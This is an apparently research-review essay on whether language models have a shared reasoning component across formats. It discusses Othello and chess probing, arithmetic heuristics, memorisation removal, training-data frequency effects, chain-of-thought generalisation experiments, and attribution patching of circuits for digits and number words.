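In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The model, Othello-GPT, never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it made almost only legal moves, even when a quarter of the possible games were left out of its training. The researchers' probes could recover the contents of most squares from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. They needed this intervention because a probe alone can find information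 that the model never uses.

Karvonen (2024) obtained similar results for chess with a small model trained on PGN records. A probe classified about 99% of the squares correctly, and changing the model's internal representation of the board changed its moves. If errors on different squares were independent, that accuracy would give a completely correct board only about 53% of the time.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that such models only continue familiar sequences. Small models trained only to predict game records developed a usable picture of the board. The experiments don't establish how the models compute that picture. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a later forum post by jylin04 and others, including Karvonen, argues that Othello-GPT updates its picture of the board with many local rules, each of which responds to a particular arrangement of moves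 and discs. Several rules can cover the same square, so the model usually gets the board right even if one of them fails.

Both accounts can be true, because a model can have and use an internal representation of the board even if it updates that representation with many local rules. A model that relies on such rules should fail more often in rare arrangements that none of them cover. Prince's experiment, in which ChessGPT often missed a check when the "+" mark was absent, is some evidence of this in chess. Together with the failures on Pleiss and colleagues' positions, it suggests that models can track the pieces much more reliably than they can detect a threat to the king.

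None of this by itself shows that a general logic component exists. Othello-GPT learned one game in one format, so even a perfect internal board might work only in that format. Someone would have to test it with another notation to find out.

### Rules of thumb in arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues give a similar account of arithmetic, which they call a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled the neurons behind particular rules, accuracy fell more on the sums those rules covered than on other sums, as we would expect if the model used the rules.

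*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different account, in which models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add by combining rotations, much as moving a clock hand forward adds hours. A neuron that responds to results with a certain last digit could be detecting the outcome of such a rotation, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the same process.

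A computation made up of many small rules can still be a general procedure. The addition method that children learn needs only 200 rules, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. It works for numbers of any length because the rules cover every case and the same rules apply in each column. A bag of heuristics lacks that guarantee, so longer numbers are a useful test. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% with two digits to 83.4% with four in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Small errors in each column could account for part of this drop, but a reliable column procedure should have lost much less.

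### Removing memorised text from a model

If recall and reasoning use different parts of a model, researchers should be able to damage one and spare the other. In October 2025, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire tried this by editing OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*).

Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights change. A direction in the weights that serves one memorised passage matters greatly for that passage but hardly at all for other text, so the loss averaged over a large sample is almost flat in that direction. A direction that the model uses for many kinds of text has higher average curvature.

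Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ. Here vⱼ is a pattern in the activations entering the layer, uᵢ is a pattern in the training signal at its output, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. They estimated the curvature of each piece as λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strong the two patterns are across about 20 million tokens. They kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They edited the feed-forward parts of three of the model's 32 layers.

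For comparison, they also used an older method, BalancedSubnet, which learns from a list of memorised passages which weights to switch off. The table gives the percentage of right answers, or of passages repeated word for word:

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Memorised historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
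| Trivia without a source text | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| True/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Deciding who is lying | 82.4 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordering seven objects from clues | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |

The edit removed most of the model's verbatim recall and damaged its arithmetic and factual memory, but barely affected its performance on these logic tasks. In one school math problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but added these to get 220 instead of 260.

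Merullo and colleagues allow that the model may have memorised its sums, or that it may use narrow directions to calculate them precisely. Their method can't distinguish these well, because arithmetic is rare in ordinary text. Even a perfect addition procedure would contribute little to curvature averaged over 20 million tokens, and the edit might delete it for that reason alone. BalancedSubnet removed nearly as many training passages with much less harm to arithmetic, which is also evidence against treating arithmetic and verbatim recall as one thing.

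The result for logic deserves some caution too. The apparent improvement on true/false expressions is about 12 questions out of 250 and could be chance. Other scores were so low before the edit that they could hardly fall. For instance, the original model scored 54.0% on a task about spotting invalid arguments, where guessing between the two answers would score about 50%. The task about liars is better evidence because the model did well on it both before and after the edit.

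The edit removed more than half of the model's success at multi-step arithmetic but did not harm logic, which suggests that the two do not rely on exactly the same machinery. A general logic component could still have survived in the high-curvature directions, if arithmetic also needs specialised machinery that the edit deleted. To exclude this, researchers would have to find an edit that harms logic but spares arithmetic, or show that disabling what the logic tasks rely on leaves arithmetic unharmed.

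## How format frequencies in training data can produce the effect

kenshin9000_ guessed that a format works when it makes up a large enough percentage of the training text. There are at least two ways this could happen. A model may get too little practice in a rare format to learn it well. Or it may learn what kind of person writes in each format, and then imitate that person's mistakes along with everything else. Call these the practice effect and the author effect. They can look alike in a table of scores, but they make different predictions.

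### The practice effect

If a share p of the training tokens is in a certain format, and mastering that format would lower the model's loss on those tokens by s on average, then the average loss over the whole text falls by

p × s

Training changes the weights more when the change lowers the overall loss more, so this product is roughly the format's pull on learning.

Suppose chess moves in SAN make up 100 of every million training tokens and moves in UCI make up one, counting each move as one token. A model that knows no chess might give the actual next move a probability of 1/30, and a model that plays well might give it 1/3. In either notation, learning to play well then lowers the loss on each move by log 30 − log 3, or about 2.3. Learning chess in SAN therefore lowers the average loss per token by 0.00023, while learning it again in UCI lowers it by only 0.0000023.

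What happens next depends on whether training time or the size of the model is the limit. Take time first, and assume that the model closes the gap in each format at a rate proportional to the format's share. After t steps it has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−kpt)

of the ability, where k is a constant. By the time it has learned 99% of chess in SAN, it has learned about 4.5% of chess in UCI. Real learning curves are less smooth than this, but the rare format would catch up if the developer trained on 100 times as much of the same mixture.

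If the model's size is the limit, more text may not help. Suppose the weights needed for chess in one notation could instead lower the average loss by 0.00001 if they were used for some other kind of text. Learning chess in SAN lowers the loss by more than that, and learning it in UCI lowers it by less. Training would therefore favour SAN over the other text, and the other text over UCI, however long it ran.

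Whether training time or model size is the limit matters for the thread's theory. When training time is limited, the effect depends on how many examples of the format the model has seen. The format's percentage of the training data matters when model size is limited, because the formats then compete for the model's capacity.

### If the rare format needs only a translation

The example so far assumes that the model must learn chess separately in each notation. If training on SAN has already produced a chess component that the model could also use for UCI, it only has to learn to read and write moves in UCI. The saving is still 2.3 per move, but there is much less to learn.

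If chess consists of 10,000 small parts and the translation consists of 100, the SAN text saves 0.00023 ÷ 10,000 per part and the UCI text saves 0.0000023 ÷ 100 per part. These amounts are equal, so UCI no longer has a hundredfold disadvantage. A large gap between a common and a rare format is therefore some evidence against a shared component. It isn't conclusive, because the translation may be hard to learn, and the model may learn rules of thumb for UCI before it learns to connect UCI to the chess component.

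The difference should be much clearer in later training on a few examples. By the formula used earlier for collecting parts at random, a model needs about 519 examples to see all 100 parts of the translation, but about 98,000 to see all 10,000 parts of chess. The numbers are invented, but a model that only lacks the translation should also improve in a recognisable way:

- After training on openings in UCI, it should improve in UCI endgames too.
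- Its play in UCI should approach its level in SAN and then level off.
- If further training on SAN games makes it stronger, it should become stronger in UCI without seeing another UCI game.

A separate UCI routine predicts none of these, although some rules of thumb would carry over from openings to endgames.

One result suggests that models can learn to use FEN with enough training. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* cites ChessLLM, a model that reached 1788 Elo after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of complete games, in training centred on FEN. That is far more data than a few hundred examples. But we don't know how many of those tokens the model needed, so we can't tell from this result whether it learned a new routine or a translation.

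### The author effect

A language model predicts what the writer of a text will put next, and a notation can be evidence about the writer. Imagine a corpus of 1,000 chess games in two notations, A and B:

| | Notation A | Notation B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games between strong players | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Games between weak players | 40 | 760 | 800 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a game in notation A comes from strong players is

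P(strong | A) = P(A | strong) × P(strong) / P(A) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.8

For notation B, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.05.

Now take a position in which strong players find the best move 70% of the time and make a certain blunder 10% of the time, while weak players find the best move 20% of the time and blunder 50% of the time. A model that has learned all of this perfectly should predict:

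| Next move | In notation A | In notation B |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% | 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 20% = 22.5% |
| Blunder | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% | 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 50% = 48% |

If the software always picks the most probable token, the model plays the best move every time in notation A and blunders every time in notation B. What it has learned about chess is the same in both cases. An experimenter who saw only the games could easily conclude that notation A activates a logic component, or that the model never learned to play in notation B.

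In this corpus, the notation that produces better play appears in 200 games and the other in 800. The practice effect alone would produce better play in the more common notation. A study of frequency alone could therefore miss the author effect, or even suggest that rarity improves play.

The moves can also show how strong the players are. In the example, each best move is 3.5 times as likely from a strong player as from a weak one. After three such moves in notation B, the odds that the players are strong rise from 1 to 19 to about 2.3 to 1. So the author effect should shrink as a well-played game goes on. A header with high ratings should nearly remove it from the start, without any further training. If the model still plays badly in notation B after such a header, it probably has a practice problem.

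The author effect does not easily explain illegal moves. Weak players' game records still contain legal moves, so imitating those players should make a model's moves worse but not illegal. In the experiment where gpt-3.5-turbo received one chess move per message, the format seemed to harm legality more than quality. The author effect should do the opposite, unless the format also suggested a writer who gets the rules wrong. The effect may still have improved play in PGN, since OpenAI's 1800 rating threshold made that format better evidence of skill.

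### Common and rare versions of a task

The best-known evidence that frequency matters comes from models that are now three years old. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 common and rare versions of simple tasks. OpenAI's training data isn't public, so they estimated frequencies from two open collections of text, C4 and the Pile. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows (percentages):

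| Task | Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Letters shifted by one | Letters shifted by two | 82 | 2 |
| Write Pig Latin | The ending "-ay" | An invented ending, "-uv" | 39 | 13 |
| Form an acronym | First letters | Second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Apply a formula | × 9/5, then + 32 | × 7/5, then + 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | Reverse order | 80 | 32 |

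GPT-4 scored at least 50% on ciphers with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in C4, and below 3% on all the others, even though a shift of two is hardly more difficult than a shift of one. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a later paper with some of the same tests, explains that ciphers let an experimenter separate frequency from difficulty, because a larger shift takes more steps but a shift of 13 is far more common than most smaller ones.

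Sorting numbers is a good control for the possibility that reverse order is simply harder. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%). In C4, "descending order" is about 1.5 times as common as "ascending order", whereas alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as its reverse.

The formula test is weaker evidence of practice because the common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Text for international readers often gives both temperatures, so the model could have recalled some of the answers instead of calculating them. McCoy and colleagues still found a large difference when they repeated the test with the same correct outputs for both formulas, but the model could still have recalled the temperature pairs.

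Most of these comparisons change the task as well as its format. A test of Pig Latin variants comes closest to changing only the format, since the variants differ only in the ending for words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, McCoy and colleagues found 68 descriptions of the variant with "-way", 46 with "-ay", 26 with "-yay" and 8 with "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy at writing in these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. The variant made no significant difference when GPT-4 translated Pig Latin back into English.

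So the rare ending made writing harder, but it isn't clear that it made reading harder. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. This matters for tests of chess notation because the model usually has to read and write the same notation. A frequency effect there may come entirely from writing the answer, in which case it is little evidence of whether the input activated anything.

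Frequencies in C4 don't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, since people use it to hide spoilers on internet forums. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training text contained a different mixture of documents. Another possibility is that forum posts rarely print the decoded text next to the coded text, while tutorials about shifts of 1 and 3 often print both. Learning to decode would then reduce a model's loss per token much more on the tutorials. The practice effect depends on p × s, so a common format can still produce little learning.

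The same project found that GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, did better but showed the same pattern, with accuracy ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. An answer in a rare format is usually an unlikely string too, so a model may do badly because the answer is rare, even if it had no trouble with the question. These models are old, and the results don't show how large either effect is in current ones.

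### Counting numbers in the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, had a better source for their counts because they tested models trained on the Pile, a public dataset. They counted how often each number appeared in it, then asked three models to add and multiply. For each task, they compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

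In the largest model, GPT-J-6B, this gap was 77.6 points for multiplication with two worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points between problems that began with 24 and those that began with 23. Even the "rare" numbers appeared on the order of millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which can make calculations easier. For example, 7 × 3 is both more common and easier than 87 × 43. Size explains little of the difference between 24 and 23, but 24 has more convenient factors. For addition, where difficulty should depend less on the particular numbers, the gap was only 16.8 points. However, GPT-J got 88.2% of the additions right, which left less room for a gap.

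A general procedure can be less reliable when it starts from a poorly learned input, so Razeghi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a model that had learned to reason should do about equally well on rare and common numbers. Their results make recall and rules of thumb more plausible, but they don't exclude an arithmetic component that processes some numbers more reliably than others. Accuracy at converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero, was nearly perfect with eight examples, and the gap between rare and common numbers almost disappeared. That fits the practice effect, since such a simple procedure needs little practice.

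The study also includes a test that is close to a change of format, though it had a different purpose. The researchers replaced the word "plus" with "#", so that the model had to infer the operation from worked examples. With two examples, accuracy on addition fell from 88.2% to 7.8%. With 16 examples, it fell from 88.6% to 26.2%.

Sixteen sums are more than enough to establish that "#" means addition, so GPT-J should have done much better if it had an addition component that it could connect to any symbol. But it may have had an addition component and not used it because it was too weak to infer the rule from the prompt. Adding a line stating that "#" means plus would test this. If accuracy then returned to nearly 88%, the model's problem was inferring the rule.

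### The "Mirage" experiments

Counting can only show that frequency and success go together. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025; not the SATQuest team) trained models from scratch, so they knew what was in the training data. The models learned two operations on short strings of letters. F1 shifts each letter by 13 places in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. For example, given APPL, a model applying F1 and then F2 should write NCCY and then CCYN.

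The models scored 100% on combinations of operations that appeared in training. After training on three of the four combinations, they were tested on the fourth, F2 followed by F2. They wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but got only 0.01% of the final answers right. They had learned to apply F2 as a second step only after F1.

In the format experiment, the researchers inserted a noise token into the test problems, deleted a token, or replaced one. Accuracy fell steadily as noise rose from 5% to 30%. They found the same trend after fine-tuning two larger models on the task. At 5% noise, Llama3-8B scored 32.3% and Qwen3-14B about 10%. At 30% noise, both scored about 1% or below.

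For a logic component, the relevant change of format is one that presents the same problem differently, such as writing the letters as numbers or putting the operations before the string. Adding noise doesn't do this. Deleting a P from APPL leaves APL, which is a different problem. Replacing a letter with noise destroys information that nobody could recover. Only inserting a noise token keeps all the original letters, but the model has never learned whether to ignore that token or treat it as part of the string.

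Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem, which states that with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how different the test data are from the training data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This is only an upper limit. Once Δ reaches 1/2, the right-hand side is at least B, and no model can have a loss above B anyway. For a format that never appeared in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem is compatible with total failure and with perfect success.

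Two other experiments are more informative about frequency. In one, the researchers varied the share of one-step and two-step problems while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. More one-step problems improved one-step performance and harmed two-step performance. This is direct evidence that the training mixture affects what a small model can do, though the researchers varied problem length, not format. Because the total was fixed, adding problems of one kind meant removing problems of the other, so we can't tell whether the share or the number of examples changed performance.

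In the other, they fine-tuned models on a small amount of data with the operations that the models had failed on. A share of only 0.015% was enough for the models to improve quickly. The researchers take this as support for their view that success depends on similarity to the training data. It could equally suggest that the models already had most of the ability, although moving one letter to the end of a string is also easy to learn from scratch.

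### Replies and conflicting results

The most direct reply to the paper is Goedecke's blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models, and that the task is computation rather than reasoning because the model never has to choose between approaches. Goedecke also objects that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who also do badly on unfamiliar problems.

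The objection about size was fair for the small model he discusses, but the paper now also includes models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch and the two larger fine-tuned ones. These failed in much the same way. The objection about computation matters less here, because a general logic component should at least be able to apply a known operation twice, whether or not we call that reasoning. Comparing the models with people would help us judge the word "mirage", but it wouldn't tell us what the models had learned.

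An experiment with a similar design but a very different outcome poses a more serious challenge. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. In one set of runs, they left one operation out of all the multi-step training problems, so it appeared only on its own. Depending on the operation left out, the model still solved 93.6% to 99.5% of three-step problems and 66.7% to 87.1% of nine-step problems.

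Pretraining can't fully explain the difference, because Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B were also pretrained but scored only 8.5% and 0.01% on new combinations in the "Mirage" tests. The variety of the training problems is a more likely reason. A model can learn three combinations of two operations without treating the steps as separate, but learning long chains of five operations one by one would be very inefficient.

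Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) offer some support for this in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They varied how many different words and sentence structures appeared in existing datasets, and found that greater variety in each went with better generalisation. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that most studies choose their training and test combinations ad hoc, which has led to inconsistent findings, so one failed combination out of four is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

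Liang and colleagues also found limits that favour the "Mirage" account. A model trained only on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step problems but only 22.3% of nine-step ones. If each step had failed independently, the three-step result would imply about 77% for nine steps, so the unfamiliar length itself reduced accuracy. Training on three-step problems raised the nine-step score to 79.3%.

The only change of format was in the written reasoning. Normally the model copied out the current string and the remaining operations at each step. When its training examples left these out, accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. Rarity doesn't explain this large drop, since the model was trained and tested on the shorter format. With that format, the model had to look back for information that the longer one repeated at each step.

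### Tracing an answer to its documents

Influence methods estimate how much a particular training document changed a particular answer, whereas counting a format treats every document that contains it as equally useful. Researchers could measure a document's influence directly by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the two models' losses on that answer, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. They therefore approximate the result from gradients, which show how training on each document or on the answer would change the weights.

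*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models reason by drawing on documents that show how to do something. If that is right, the number of documents that contain the answer matters less than the number that demonstrate the method. Researchers could apply this idea to chess by finding the training documents that most influenced a move the model gives correctly in UCI. If many of them were SAN games, that would favour a shared component. If almost all were UCI games, that would favour a separate routine, although it could also mean that the search mainly detects documents with similar tokens. Repeating the search for a wrong move in the same notation would be a useful check.

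### How to test whether frequency is the cause

Anyone with access to a model's training text can count how often each format appears, and the text of OLMo-2 is public. The count should be of tokens or problems, because one file may hold a single game or a million. It should also include repeats, since developers often train on some sources several times. A program can easily recognise UCI moves such as `g1f3`, but a SAN move such as `e4` could also be a spreadsheet cell, so SAN is safer to count in sequences of moves. Such a count would help test the explanation in the chess training study, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, which attributes its models' failure to minimal coverage of chess in pretraining, because nobody measured that coverage.

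A correlation between the counts and the scores would still leave many other explanations, because common formats differ from rare ones in more than frequency:

- They may be shorter, or divide into more convenient tokens.
- They may carry extra information, as SAN does when it marks captures and checks.
- Stronger or more careful writers may prefer them.
- They may appear in more varied contexts, or more often beside an explanation.
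- Their answers may be more probable as text.

Some of these could even be the reason why a format became common, since people tend to adopt notations that make problems easier.

To establish the cause, researchers would have to train models that differ only in how often each format appears in their training data. Chess suits this because small models can learn to play it and a program can convert any game from one notation to another. Half the models could train on games written 99% in SAN and 1% in UCI, and the other half on the same games with the shares reversed. If each model plays best in the notation it saw most, frequency is the cause, but if all of them play better in SAN, the notation itself has an advantage.

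Researchers should assign games to notations at random, so that the notation carries no information about the players. They could then measure the author effect by training another set of models on strong players' games in SAN and an equal number of weak players' games in UCI.

One more variation would bear directly on the logic component. Keep the number of UCI games fixed, add more and more SAN games, train long enough to use all of them, and test the models in UCI:

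| What the model has learned | Effect of extra SAN games on play in UCI |
|---|---|
| Separate routines, with room for both | None |
| Separate routines that compete for room | Worse |
| A shared chess component and a translation | Better |

This comparison separates accounts that a frequency count can't, because UCI's share of the text falls in all three cases. An improvement in UCI would mean that the model can apply what it learned from SAN to UCI, even as UCI becomes rarer. To check that the improvement exceeds what any extra text provides, a control group should receive the same amount of ordinary prose instead of SAN games. A second control could use SAN games with random legal moves. If these helped as much as real games, the model would be transferring its knowledge of the rules between formats, but not its judgement about which moves are good.

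## Checking whether two formats use the same neurons

Retraining a model on different mixtures of formats is expensive, so researchers can instead take an existing open-weight model, find the neurons it relies on in each of two formats, and compare the two sets. They have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic, where digits and number words share far more neurons than expected by chance. It is harder to judge whether this overlap amounts to a single arithmetic component.

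### Patching

A neuron can be active during a sum without affecting the answer, so measuring activity isn't enough. Patching measures the effect directly. It uses two inputs that differ in one respect and have different answers, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 - 22 =". Software records the activations while the model reads the plus problem, then records the output for the minus problem. The model then reads the minus problem again, but the software replaces one neuron's activation with its value from the plus problem. If the output moves from 22 towards 66, that neuron's activation distinguishes the two problems and influences the answer.

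Researchers can also put a value from the minus problem into the plus problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that this tests whether a unit is necessary for the right answer, while the first direction tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore that answer. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than necessity.

The results of patching depend on the pair of inputs. If both inputs are addition problems that start with 44, a neuron that represents "the first number is 44" has the same activation in both, so swapping that activation changes nothing, even if the model can't add without the neuron.

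### A faster estimate

A mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and patching needs a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If M is a measure of the output and aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, the neuron's score is

scoreᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

where x is the plus problem, x′ is the minus problem, and the gradient ∂M/∂aᵢ is the slope of M at x′. The score is the size of the change times the effect per unit of change. It takes one forward run on each problem and one backward pass, which computes the gradient for every neuron. For patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same estimate to rank the connections in a model and remove the least important ones,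 which leaves a circuit.

The formula assumes that M changes linearly with a neuron's activation. Suppose M instead stays flat until the activation passes 1 and then rises steeply. Changing the activation from 0 to 3 has a large effect, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the neuron scores zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this failure and a common remedy, averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also reports two classes of failure in the basic method.

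These errors are usually tolerable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tested the estimate on GPT-2 and found that it recovered 95% of the 20 attention heads that real patching identified. But it ranked one head 27th that should have been 7th, underestimating its effect by a factor of 4.4. In a comparison of formats, the estimate could miss a neuron in one format but detect it in the other, making the two circuits look more different than they are. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then checking the top candidates with real patching.

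### From 22 to 66

To compare digits with number words, de Varda and colleagues at MIT needed an output measure that works in any format, even when the model is usually wrong. They paired each problem with a version in which every plus is a minus and every minus a plus. For 44 + 22, the measure starts from the model's preference for the answer 66 over the answer 22 when it reads an input z:

m(z) = log P(66 | z) − log P(22 | z)

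They then rescaled it to 0 on the minus problem and 1 on the plus problem:

M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

Suppose the model gives 66 a probability of 90% and 22 a probability of 1% on the plus problem, and the reverse on the minus problem. Then m is 4.5 on the plus problem and −4.5 on the minus problem, a difference of 9. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the plus problem and 0.5 on the minus problem, and m rises by 0.6 per unit of activation, its score is 1.5 × 0.6 / 9 = 0.1. Patching this neuron should move the model about a tenth of the way from answering 22 to answering 66.

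The formula uses the model's own two answers, even if they are wrong. If the model answers "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" with "sixty-eight", the calculation uses sixty-eight. Using the correct answer, sixty-six, would locate the neurons that could have produced that answer instead of the neurons the model actually used. The researchers dropped problems if the model gave the same answer to both versions or if the two versions had different numbers of tokens.

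They scored only the feed-forward neurons at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer. The comparison therefore leaves out the attention heads and most of the processing of the numbers in the prompt.

### Digits, English, Spanish and Italian

The experiment covered 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Each model attempted the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits, English, Spanish and Italian, after one worked example in the same format. The problems had two or three terms of two or three digits each, and half required a carry.

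For each model and format, the researchers averaged each neuron's score over the problems and called the top 1% of neurons the circuit for that format. The last column gives the correlation, across the 13 models, between the overlap of the language's circuit with the model's digit circuit and the model's accuracy in that language.

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean Jaccard overlap with digits | Correlation of overlap and accuracy |
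|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

The languages ranked in the same order in every model, by both accuracy and overlap. We would expect this if models solved sums written in words with the machinery they use for digits, and did so more successfully in languages they handle better in general.

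The correlations across models are less certain. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value from about 0.34 to 0.92. The models also aren't independent, since four are versions of Qwen-3 and three are from the Llama 3 series. Larger models may be better at number words and, for separate reasons, have more overlap, so it would help to compare models of similar size.

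### How much sharing is 0.145?

The chance level of about 0.005 for 1% circuits follows from their size. Two random sets that each contain a share q of the neurons have q² in common and 2q − q² in total, so their expected Jaccard overlap is about

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

The overlap between digits and English is nearly 30 times the chance level.

Jaccard overlap also makes sharing look smaller than it is. If two sets of equal size have a fraction s of their members in common, then J = s / (2 − s), which gives

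s = 2J / (1 + J)

An overlap of 0.145 means that the digit and English circuits each share about 25% of their neurons with the other. The figures for Spanish and Italian are about 14% and 13%. In a model with 400,000 neurons, each circuit would contain 4,000. Two random circuits of that size would share about 40 neurons, while the digit and English circuits would share about 1,000.

The fact that three quarters of each circuit is not shared does not by itself show that the formats use separate routines, because circuits found twice for the same task can differ nearly as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two attribution methods to six tasks, including addition, in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average neuron overlap of only 0.16. Circuits also differed between individual examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared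 in the circuits for at least half of the examples typically made up only 3.9% of the circuit for any one example.

Their circuits had different sizes from those in the MIT experiment, and averaging over 2,000 problems should give a more stable result than single examples. So 0.16 isn't a strict ceiling, but it suggests that 1.0 is the wrong standard. A better standard would be the overlap between circuits from two random halves of the digit problems.

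The comparison also needs a baseline, because some neurons may matter for almost any task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method could achieve a high overlap by selecting the same circuit for every task. Comparing the digit circuit with one for an unrelated task would show how much of the 0.145 overlap is specific to arithmetic.

There are at least three reasons why the overlap could be low even if the model had a single arithmetic component.

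- **Rare tokens.** *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports on a task that only requires copying, with tokens of different frequency in the training text. The 75 circuits, from five models, differed with token frequency and even between repeated searches at the same frequency. Yet in all but the smallest model, a core shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Those circuits consisted of connections between larger parts of the model, not neurons, but number words in Italian are presumably much rarer than digits in the training text too.
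- **Wrong answers.** The Italian circuit comes almost entirely from wrong answers, because that is what the models mostly gave. The overlap may be low because the models were failing, whatever the reason for the failure. Recalculating it from correct answers alone would test this.
- **The place of measurement.** According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 8B uses largely separate neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. Llama writes 66 as one token, so it needs both digits at once. In words it starts with "sixty", and needs the units digit only later. A measurement just before the answer would then find fewer neurons in common.

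### Running one format on the other's circuit

High overlap can also be misleading. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a circuit for choosing the right name in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The circuit contained at least 90% of the parts of one researchers had found by hand, but it reproduced none of the model's performance, presumably because it lacked an essential part.

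A more direct test is to make the model solve problems in one format with the circuit from another. Kisako and colleagues did this with sums of three terms, such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". They kept the activity along a circuit's connections and replaced everything else with values from a different sum. On their scale, 0 means the model behaves as if it had been given the other sum, and 1 means it behaves normally.

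| Model | Digit sums, digit circuit | Digit sums, word circuit | Word sums, word circuit | Word sums, digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

In every model except Gemma, using the other format's circuit lowered performance by at most 0.07. In Gemma, the digit circuit handled word sums better than the word circuit did. These results are hard to explain if each format has its own routine.

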